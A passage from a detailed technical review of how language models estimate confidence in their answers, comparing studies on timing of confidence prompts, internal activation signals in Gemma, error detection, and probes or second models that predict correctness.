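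A rival explanation is that models overrate an answer because it is their own, and AFCE asks for confidence before there is an answer to overrate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured this effect in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

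The effect on confidence is clear, but the improvement in calibration is harder to interpret. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the model rate all four options of each question. Three quarters of the rated answers were therefore wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If answering interferes with self-assessment, asking for confidence in a separate prompt should help even after the model has answered. If models favour their own answers, a separate prompt will help only if it hides the answer or who wrote it.

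### Reasoning first

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that models trained to reason at length were generally better calibrated than ordinary models. If working on an answer harmed self-assessment, the extra reasoning should have made calibration worse. The researchers compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and gave both its answer and its confidence in one reply. The reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

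Greater accuracy doesn't explain this. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, R1-Distill-Qwen and its ordinary counterpart got 73% and 72% right, but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. The count of 33 is less certain, because the published results for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, on all six sets of questions. One set of results is probably a copying error. This also weakens the comparison between Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes, otherwise the cleanest in the study.

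Yoon and colleagues then interrupted the models at eleven points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence score. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and on one set of questions they were best calibrated before any reasoning. All three models in the main AFCE test were ordinary ones, so the crowding-out explanation could hold for ordinary models but not for reasoning models.

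To find out which part of the reasoning helped, the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had it give its answer and confidence again.

| Reasoning available to the model | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the part about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
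| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Calibration changed little without the explicit discussion of confidence, but removing the alternatives and second thoughts, and leaving only the steps that supported the final answer, made it about as bad as with no reasoning. One-sided reasoning seems to leave the model as overconfident as no reasoning does. The top-k prompt may have worked so well for Claude because it too makes the model consider other answers.

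Ordinary models can benefit in the same way. Yoon and colleagues showed three such models examples of exploratory reasoning, and calibration improved in all three. The largest change was in GLM-4, whose ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and whose AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Forcing reasoning models to keep reasoning for longer did not reliably help.

These results are compatible with the finding that AFCE beat the quiz prompt, because Yoon and colleagues never asked for confidence before an answer, and Xu and colleagues never let the models reason in writing before giving an AFCE estimate. But the results count against the general claim that answering interferes with self-assessment. How the model reaches its answer seems to affect its self-assessment more than whether it answers does.

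### Before and after in newer models

Confidence scores given before and after the answer also measure different things. *CALIBER* (2026), which proposes training models to give both, defines the first as the probability of success given only the question, and the second as the probability given the question, the reasoning and the answer. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem 70% of the time. Before it answers, its confidence should be 70% for every such problem. Afterwards, it should lower its score for any answer in which it detects a mistake and raise it slightly for the others. Both sets of scores can be perfectly calibrated, but only the later scores can separate right answers from wrong ones among these problems.

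Evidence from newer models mostly favours asking afterwards. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models rate their confidence on individual questions twice. The first prompt told the model not to solve the problem, but to consider how complex it was and how the model might fail, and then give a percentage. After the model answered, another prompt asked how likely its answer was to be correct. Both ratings were given in separate replies from the answer.

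| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, factual recall | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual recall | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

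Across all seven models and three kinds of task, asking for confidence after the answer gave a lower ECE in 19 of 21 cases and a higher AUROC in 20. The AUROC exception was Claude on logic, where asking beforehand did better. Most of the differences are small. The largest is for Claude on mathematics, where confidence given before the answer was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude's improvement in ECE on logic is doubtful. Kale's *Beyond Calibration* reports the same after-answer ECE in five of the six cases it shares for Claude and one other model, but gives 0.47 instead of 0.27 for Claude on logic, which would make asking afterwards clearly worse.

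The ECE figures look worse than they would in ordinary use because Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the sample. A model that normally gets 95% of questions right and gives 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it will look 30 points overconfident on a sample in which it got 65% right. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right answers in this way, so it is the safer basis for comparison here.

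Kale's study is the closest test of AFCE's central idea on 2026 models, but it isn't a replication, because it has no sets of ten questions and no prompt that asks for an answer and a score together. When each score had its own prompt, asking for confidence before the answer was usually slightly worse than asking after it. This suggests that AFCE's advantage over the quiz prompt didn't come from asking early. The advantage may have come from using a separate prompt, or from something specific to estimates for whole sets.

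Results for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, suggest the opposite. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for a probability of success before, during and after a task. Estimates made beforehand tended to distinguish successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Agents were still overconfident when asked early. Some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. The best calibration came from a prompt that told the reviewing model to look for bugs. The chatbots studied by Cash and colleagues also often estimated their scores more accurately before a task than after it.

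The difference may arise because an agent's finished work is long and looks convincing, so a model that reviews it without looking for faults may accept it. A short answer to a mathematics problem is easier to check. Telling the model to find bugs may help in the same way as the alternatives in a reasoning model's text, by making the model consider how it could be wrong.

Xu and colleagues asked for a score out of ten either before the answers in a different prompt or after them in the same prompt, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of a separate prompt. An experiment could separate them by also asking before the answers in the same prompt and after them in a different one, using the same ten questions each time. Running each version with and without letting the models reason first would also show whether AFCE still helps models that already consider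 alternatives before they answer.

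## Whether a model evaluates its own answer or only judges difficulty

A confidence score requested before the model answers can reflect how hard the question is, but not whether the answer contains a mistake. This limitation matters only if models examine their finished answers when asked to score them afterward. They might instead give much the same score they would have given from the question alone.

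In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked inside a model for an evaluation of its own answer. They mainly studied the company's open model Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

### Computed on request or stored in advance

The prompt contained a question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a line break, a list of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. Gemma then wrote one of the classes.

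Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses. Gemma might work out its confidence from the question and answer only at the final colon, after the request for a rating. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result and retrieve it at the final colon.

The line break after the answer helps to tell these apart. Gemma processes text in one direction, so its activations at any token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. At the line break, it has read the answer but not the request for a rating. If Gemma computes confidence only on request, there should be no confidence signal at the line break for an experimenter to change. If it stores an evaluation there, changing that signal should change the rating. The effect should also appear in earlier layers at the line break than at the final colon. (Layers are successive stages of processing, and Gemma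 has 62, numbered from 0.)

### Changing the signal at the line break

Kumaran and colleagues first used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activations for 25 answers that Gemma rated "No chance" from the average for 25 that it rated "Almost certain". They tested 200 questions for each layer and position. Adding the direction at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was largest at layers 21–25 for the line break and at layers 30–35 for the final colon. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

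The researchers write that their interventions kept activations within the range of natural variation, but their published figures for the stronger of the two main steering settings fall outside that range. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation for the effect of steering, because steering at the next token moved activations almost as far and was ineffective.

They then used patching, which tests whether the signal at one position is enough to restore a rating. For 200 questions with high confidence ratings, they replaced the answer with an average of other answers, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, at layer 25, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the next token. Restoring them at the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, but both hypotheses predict this because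 Gemma generates its rating directly from that position.

To test whether the line break was necessary, the researchers replaced its activations with an average from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, a method called noising. Across 400 questions, this changed some ratings but left most of the behaviour unchanged. The effect was again largest at layer 25.

Given these results, the line break could still hold a copy of the answer, which Gemma evaluates later. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by swapping activations at the line break between questions, with 400 trials in each condition. If those activations held only the answer's content, activations from another question should disrupt the rating in the same way whether they came from a high-confidence or a low-confidence trial. Instead, activations from a low-confidence trial lowered a high rating, and those from a high-confidence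 trial raised a low one. Swaps between trials of similar confidence had much smaller effects, and the difference was largest at layer 26.

### Following the signal through the prompt

A token receives information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which researchers can block between chosen positions. If Gemma computes confidence on request at the final colon, blocking that colon's access to the question and answer should change many ratings. If it instead retrieves an evaluation stored at the line break, blocking the colon's access to the line break should affect the ratings more.

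The long prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the final colon, so Kumaran and colleagues also used a short one that asked for a number from 0 to 9. The short-prompt results come from 500 trials.

| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Final colon to question and answer | about 10% |
| Long | All later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
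| Long | The same, except for the line break | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| Long | The same, except for the line break | 40% |
| Short | Final colon to question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon to the line break | about 21% |
| Short | Line break to the answer | about 20% |

Blocking an irrelevant connection also changed about 10% of ratings, so the final colon evidently doesn't get its information directly from the question and answer. In the short prompt, blocking the connection from the answer to the line break had the most effect at layers 22–28, and blocking the connection from the line break to the colon had the most effect at layers 30–36. This order is consistent with a signal passing from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

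In the long prompt, blocking the direct connection from the colon to the line break had no effect. The researchers think the signal reached the colon through the tokens in between, but those tokens include the request itself. When only the line break could read the answer, 40% of ratings still changed, which suggests that later tokens normally read the answer too. Some of the evaluation may therefore happen on request, though not at the final colon.

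Kumaran and colleagues call the stored evaluation the dominant route but not the only one. The experiments show that the route exists, but a recovery of 24.3% and changes in a fifth of ratings don't establish that it is dominant.

The prompt also began by introducing a question and an answer that the model had given earlier. Gemma was reading a finished answer, in a context that may already have suggested a review. The result is good evidence that Gemma evaluates an answer before it reads the request for a rating, but weaker evidence that it does so whenever it answers a question.

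### What the stored signal contains

Token probabilities should largely predict verbal confidence if it is first-order, meaning that it just repeats the signal that produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of each answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10.0% of the variation in verbal confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38% at layer 40. Gemma's own ratings of the same answers in a different version of the prompt explained only 40%, so no measure could be expected to explain all the variation.

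They also examined the colon immediately before the answer, where Gemma computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. Activations there explained about 20% of the variation in confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. This analysis limited overfitting differently, which is probably why its figure for the line break is higher than the one above. Steering, patching and noising at the colon had no effect.

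Gemma's confidence therefore depends on something that becomes available after the answer. That dependence doesn't necessarily make the confidence more accurate. Gemma's verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for average token probability, so any other information in the verbal score did not make it the better predictor of correctness.

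The main results held for Gemma on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, though some effects were weaker. They also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, where steering had less effect. They held only partly for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping worked at its line break, but noising had no effect. Information about Magistral's confidence increased over its written reasoning and peaked at the last token before the final answer, so the copy at the line break was probably not needed.

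Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether role-play changes the model's stored evaluation or only the rating it writes. Their method could help show whether role-play affects a model's self-assessment or only its imitation of a character.

### Catching its own errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same signal helps Gemma recognise mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It then received each answer again, judged whether that answer was correct, and answered the question a second time.

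Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught only about a third of its errors. These percentages imply that when it did reject an answer, the answer was wrong about 84% of the time. Second attempts raised its accuracy to 79.2%.

The researchers argue that a purely first-order system could not detect errors. That holds for a choice between two options, but on an open question the most probable answer may have only a 10% probability, so a first-order system could reasonably classify it as wrong.

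Their measurements are stronger evidence. Among wrong answers, verbal confidence predicted which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.737), but token probabilities did not (0.481). Activations at the line break predicted this much better, at 0.958. Because all of these answers were wrong, the figures don't measure how well Gemma separates right answers from wrong ones. On that task, verbal confidence and token probability were again nearly equal, at 0.74 and 0.76.

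The follow-up also included wrong answers that Gemma had not produced. Gemma rejected these more reliably than its own errors, and rejected implausible ones most reliably. A judgment based only on the question's difficulty would not change with the answer, so Gemma must have used the answer. Gemma may miss more of its own errors because whatever made them seem right when it answered also makes them seem right when it checks them.

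Activations at the line break also partly predicted which errors Gemma could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that it changed, they predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.614, while its stated confidence and other outward signs did no better than chance. The advantage remained after the researchers controlled for a question-only estimate of whether Gemma knew the answer.

In a patching experiment with 1,000 questions, restoring the line break recovered about 74% of Gemma's lost ability to detect errors. Noising the line break alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much the same signal. The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B.

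### Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

An internal evaluation may assess something other than whether the answer is true. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The models had not been told about this decision when they gave their ratings.

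In four models without written reasoning, including GPT-4o, verbal confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 when models chose a confidence class and 0.20 when they gave a number, compared with about 0.02 for token probabilities. Kumaran then removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could explain. The rest still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness almost at chance. Four reasoning models also showed a gap between predicting the decision and predicting correctness.

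This changes how to interpret the 38% in the earlier study. The part of verbal confidence that token probabilities don't explain may mostly reflect whether the model will stand by its answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* is compatible with this, since its largest effects are also on the model's later judgment of its answer.

Some smaller models' confidence barely depends on the answer. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that each model usually gave different answers almost the same confidence. Some of the answers may have been equally good or equally bad, which would justify similar scores. But the models' ordinary confidence also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.56. After training to make their confidence depend on the answer, both models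 reached about 0.77 on trivia, so the answers contained useful information that their scores had not reflected before.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a different failure, in which the components that inflated confidence responded to the answer the model had committed to, but largely regardless of whether it was correct.

### Whether confidence is specific to the model

Moran and Whiting also asked whether, when one of their 20 models says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first is more likely to get it right. If a model's confidence reflects only how hard a question is for models in general, it should predict another model's successes about as well as its own.

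They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to judge, without attempting a particular question, how likely it is to succeed, beyond any signal it shares with other models. To test for this, they asked the model for a yes-or-no judgment, usually before it answered. For example, they asked whether it could answer a question without a passage that contained the information. In a second version, the model had already succeeded with the help and judged whether it could have succeeded without it. Neither version asked whether a particular finished answer was correct.

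For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting correlated the difference in confidence with the difference in results. A calculation with covariances shows why this isolates self-knowledge. Let c be 1 if a model says yes and 0 if it says no, and let p be 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For models A and B,

cov(c_A − c_B, p_A − p_B) = [cov(c_A, p_A) + cov(c_B, p_B)] − [cov(c_A, p_B) + cov(c_B, p_A)]

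The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence tracks its own results, and the second measures how well it tracks the other model's results. If the two are equal, the difference is zero, however good the confidence scores are. Moran and Whiting used a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, instead of a covariance, but the logic is similar.

The average τ was 0.037 on the factual questions in SQuAD, 0.025 on the mathematics problems in Omni-MATH and 0.072 on those in MathBench. These values are small but higher than chance would produce. Differences in ability between models can explain most of them. A strong, confident model answers yes to medium-hard questions where a weak, cautious one answers no, and only the strong model gets those questions right. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared everywhere except on MathBench.

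The signal there came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, with a median τ of 0.129. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported the result. Moran and Whiting exclude this from their definition because the model has used its ability before judging it. The method is good for someone who needs an accurate score, but the score then depends on an answer.

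They also compared which questions models found hard with which ones models said were hard. On SQuAD the correlation was 0.591, but it fell to 0.230 when they left out questions on which nearly all models had the same result or gave the same judgment. On Omni-MATH it fell from 0.431 to 0.075. They describe this collapse as general, but in one of their eleven comparisons the correlation only fell from 0.360 to 0.344. In that comparison, models that had succeeded on MathBench questions judged whether they had needed help.

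Finally, they tested how well a model's confidence predicted its own correct answers, compared with the average judgment of all the models.

| Questions and model | AUROC, own confidence | AUROC, all models' average |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
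| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

The average did better in six of seven cases. Averaging over many models cancels their individual errors, so this doesn't prove that the models lacked private information. Asking one model 20 times, as Moran and Whiting did, leaves its systematic errors in place. A better test would be to add the model's own confidence to the average and see whether the prediction improves.

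Yes-or-no answers are also a coarse measure of confidence, because a model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure may both say yes. The study is good evidence that any individual self-knowledge in these judgments is small, but it doesn't show that there is none.

### What would count against the shared-difficulty account

The account would be hard to defend if two equally accurate models disagreed about which questions they could answer, and each tended to be right about itself without solving the questions first. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a weak version of this pattern in the activations of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They predicted the success of each of three models from activations recorded while either that model or another one read the question.

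Over all questions, a model's own activations were not consistently better than another model's at predicting whether its answer was right. But two models were usually both right or both wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so another model's activations could serve as a substitute. On questions where only one of the two models was right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

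So a model has some private information about its factual knowledge before it answers, but not much, and it may not use that information when it states a confidence score. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no advantage from private information when it trained a predictor on the records of many models. The predictor worked as well on other models as on the one it was built from.

### Why the two main findings can both be true

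*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* examines what affects a model's rating of a finished answer. Moran and Whiting ask whether a model's judgments, most of them made before it answers, fit its own results better than they fit other models' results. A model could evaluate its finished answer without having any special information about its own abilities.

Checking an answer doesn't necessarily require information that only the answering model has. If Gemma answers that Canberra is the capital of New Zealand, any model that can correctly name the capital can identify the mistake. In the Gemma experiments, the prompt included the answer, so another model could have read it just as well. Kumaran and colleagues did not have another model rate the same answers, so their results show that Gemma evaluates its answer, but not that only Gemma could make that evaluation.

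The stored signal could also partly reflect general difficulty, because the line break comes after both the question and the answer. In the swapping experiment, the high and low ratings came from different questions, so a transplanted low rating might have reflected doubt about the answer or just a hard question. Gemma's responses to wrong answers from elsewhere are better evidence that it checks the answer, but those answers were easier to reject than its own mistakes.

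The two studies are compatible. The first does not show that models know their own particular weaknesses, and the second does not show that models cannot learn anything from reading their answers, because neither experiment tested those claims.

### What a score before the answer loses

In an invented example, a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 50 of 100 hard ones. A confidence score based only on difficulty gives 90% to every easy question and 50% to every hard one. This score is perfectly calibrated, but because it ignores the model's answers, it can't distinguish right from wrong ones within each group. Its AUROC is 0.74, about the same as that of Gemma's verbal confidence.

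Suppose the model rereads its answers and rejects them at Gemma's rates, 32% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, at both levels of difficulty. If it ranks the rejected answers below all others, AUROC rises to 0.81. A score requested before the model answers would not get this improvement. The improvement would be smaller if the model mostly caught errors on hard questions, where its score was already low.

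The loss affects discrimination but not calibration, so it matters little for AFCE's estimates of whole sets. It does matter to someone deciding which of ten answers to check.

Kale's comparison of scores before and after answering suggests that how much waiting helps depends on the model and the task. The five smaller open models gained little from waiting even on mathematics, where their average AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. Claude gained a lot there, but this doesn't show that it checked its answers, since a model can also infer from a long solution that a problem was harder than it looked.

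### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test whether a model evaluates its own answer or only judges difficulty by comparing its confidence in different answers to the same question. They would sample many answers to each question from one model and keep the questions that received both right and wrong answers. A confidence score requested before the model answers is the same for every answer to a question, so its AUROC within each question is exactly 0.5. If scores requested after the model answers have a higher within-question AUROC, they contain information about the answer that the earlier score could not.

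Rare answers are more often wrong, so a model might do well on this test just by giving low scores to answers it seldom produces. To check for this, the researchers should also compare right and wrong answers with similar token probabilities. They should run the test both with and without written reasoning during the rating. Forbidding it makes it harder for the model to solve the question again, but practical users will care about the better score however the model obtains it.

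A second model with similar accuracy should rate the same answers, with no indication of which model wrote them. If both models distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well, the useful information is in the answers themselves and is available to other models. If each model is better than the other at judging its own answers, each has information about those answers that the other lacks.

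Repeating the swap at the line break with right and wrong answers to the same question would then show whether the stored evaluation contains this information. If scores given afterwards stay near 0.5 within each question, asking beforehand loses almost nothing and avoids generating an answer first.

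## Reading confidence from internal activations or from a second model

A few thousand questions with correct answers are enough to train a predictor of whether a model answers correctly, as an alternative to prompting the model to state its confidence. The predictor can be an extra output layer, a probe or a second language model. All three learn from records of which questions the model got right, but they differ in whether their input includes the model's answer.

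### Two scores from 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied two scores in the company's own models of up to 52 billion parameters. The first, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being true, and needs no training. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%, but adding twenty examples improved calibration. On short-answer tasks, P(True) also improved when the model saw five of its own answers before judging one of them.

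The second score, P(IK), is the probability that "I know". It depends on the question alone and requires training. The model first wrote 30 answers to each trivia question, with some randomness. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with "don't know". The researchers added an output layer at the last token of the question and trained it, along with the rest of the model, to minimise the cross-entropy loss

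loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for "know" and 0 for "don't know". Over those 30 copies, the loss is lowest when p is 20/30, so the layer learns to give a probability.

The table shows how the largest model's P(IK) transferred to new tasks. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

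| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

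The four tasks are those in the first four rows, so P(IK) was never trained on the word problems. After training on trivia alone, it ranked arithmetic problems very well but was poorly calibrated on them, with a Brier score not much better than that of a constant 50%. On story completion, nearly all the P(IK) scores were low, and a constant 50% would have had a better Brier score.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

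### A probe that sees only the question

Training P(IK) changed the whole model, whereas a probe leaves the model as it is. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a very simple one for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

1. The model reads a question, and the experimenter saves its activations at the last token, before it writes anything.
2. The model answers, and the experimenter marks the answer.
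3. After many questions, the experimenter averages the activations for the questions the model got right and, separately, for those it got wrong. The direction w is the first average minus the second.
4. For a new question with activations h, the score is (h − m) · w / |w|, where m is the midpoint between the two averages.

This procedure only computes two averages and subtracts one from the other, so it has no loss to minimise. The score is a position along a line, not a probability, so the study reports discrimination but not calibration. Converting positions into percentages would require another set of marked answers.

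The researchers trained the probe on trivia and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question, produced by an unrelated OpenAI model. The table gives the average AUROC across the six models, calculated from the published results.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
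|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier did best on trivia, so much of a trivia question's difficulty can be predicted from its wording. The classifier did much worse on most new subjects, while the probe stayed accurate on several of them. The researchers conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence. But they didn't test activations from another language model. When Ashuach and colleagues did, the other model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. The probe may therefore be detecting how hard questions are in general, using a signal that transfers to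 new subjects better than wording does.

The researchers also write that the probe beat the best alternative on arithmetic by 28 to 39 points of AUROC. But their published results show gains of roughly 17 to 35 points for five models and a loss of 8 points for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.913.

The trivia probe was close to chance on word problems for every model. Probes did reasonably well on the set of questions they were trained on, so the activations seem to contain some information about success in mathematics, but in a different direction from the one for trivia.

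The probe performed well when trained on about 160 labeled questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. Training took under three minutes on a CPU, although collecting activations for the whole study took about 160 hours on GPUs. Because the score is available before the model writes anything, a system could send a hard question elsewhere without first generating an answer.

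### A second model that reads the text

A second model needs only the text of questions and answers, so it also works for models whose internals are hidden. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to predict the confidence of Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5, both long superseded. Their method, APRICOT, starts by sorting questions into clusters with similar meanings and working out what share of each cluster the answering model got right. DeBERTa then reads a question and its answer and learns to predict that share, with the loss

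loss = (predicted confidence − accuracy in the cluster)²

This target is the same for every question in a cluster, whether the answer was right or wrong. The answer could still help predict it, because most clusters contained only three questions, and in those each answer's own result made up a third of the target.

APRICOT had the highest AUROC for both models on both sets of questions, between 0.72 and 0.83, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.02 and 0.09. On trivia, GPT-3.5's stated percentages were better calibrated than APRICOT (an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.06) but separated right answers from wrong ones less well (an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.72). Based on the published emissions, training APRICOT once used about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour of electricity.

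*Generalized Correctness Models* describes a larger version, built on Qwen3-8B. The second model takes the name of the answering model, the question and the full reply, and outputs "yes" or "no" to whether the reply is correct. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on that word, and the score is the probability of "yes". The training data came from eight models, each answering about 10,000 questions from MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects.

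For answers by Llama-3-70B, this general predictor had an AUROC of 0.849 and an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.584 and 0.200 for Llama's own P(True) without training. The general predictor also had a higher average AUROC than predictors trained on a single model's answers (0.866 compared with 0.825), but it had eight times as many training examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap shrank from 0.033 to 0.018 when both kinds of predictor were trained until they stopped improving. Scoring one answer took about an eighth of a second.

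The researchers attribute the predictor's success to learning from models' past results. It partly learned each model's habits, but most of what it learned must apply to any model. When they removed the answering model's name from a version that otherwise saw only the question and the chosen option, its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847.

When a model judges an answer, its knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than whether it wrote the answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to judge each other's answers as well as their own. On Llama's answers, Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.875 and Llama reached 0.788. When neither could see the answers, they were almost equal, at 0.753 and 0.747. Qwen was more accurate on these questions, so it could probably recognise more of Llama's mistakes. This favours using a stronger model to check a weaker model's answers, but users of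 the strongest available model don't have that option.

A second model can be useful even if it is far simpler than a language model. Moran and Whiting fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to surface features of the reasoning that models wrote while deciding whether they could answer a question. On three of six benchmarks, the classifier did better than the median model's own yes-or-no judgment. The reasoning evidently contained information that the final "yes" or "no" left out.

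### How much the answer adds

Two of these studies trained the same kind of predictor with and without the answer, on the same questions.

| Predictor and answering model | AUROC, question only | AUROC, with answer | ECE, question only | ECE, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa on Vicuna, trivia | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DeBERTa on Vicuna, questions about a text | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
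| DeBERTa on GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| DeBERTa on GPT-3.5, questions about a text | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on one model | 0.735 | 0.857 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on eight models | 0.781 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

Access to the answer improved discrimination in all six cases, usually by about 0.1, but had little effect on calibration. This is expected if a score based on the question alone can't reflect a mistake in a particular answer.

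The exception is GPT-3.5 on trivia, where the answer added almost nothing. DeBERTa may contain too few facts to detect the mistakes of a model that got 85% of these questions right.

An intermediate version of the Qwen predictors saw the letter of the chosen option but not the rest of the reply. It reached 0.810 and 0.852, between the two extremes in each case. Both the choice and the explanation around it therefore help predict whether the answer is right.

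A probe can also read activations after the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained one on the final layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had just written its reasoning and answer. The predicted confidence is

p = σ(θ · φ)

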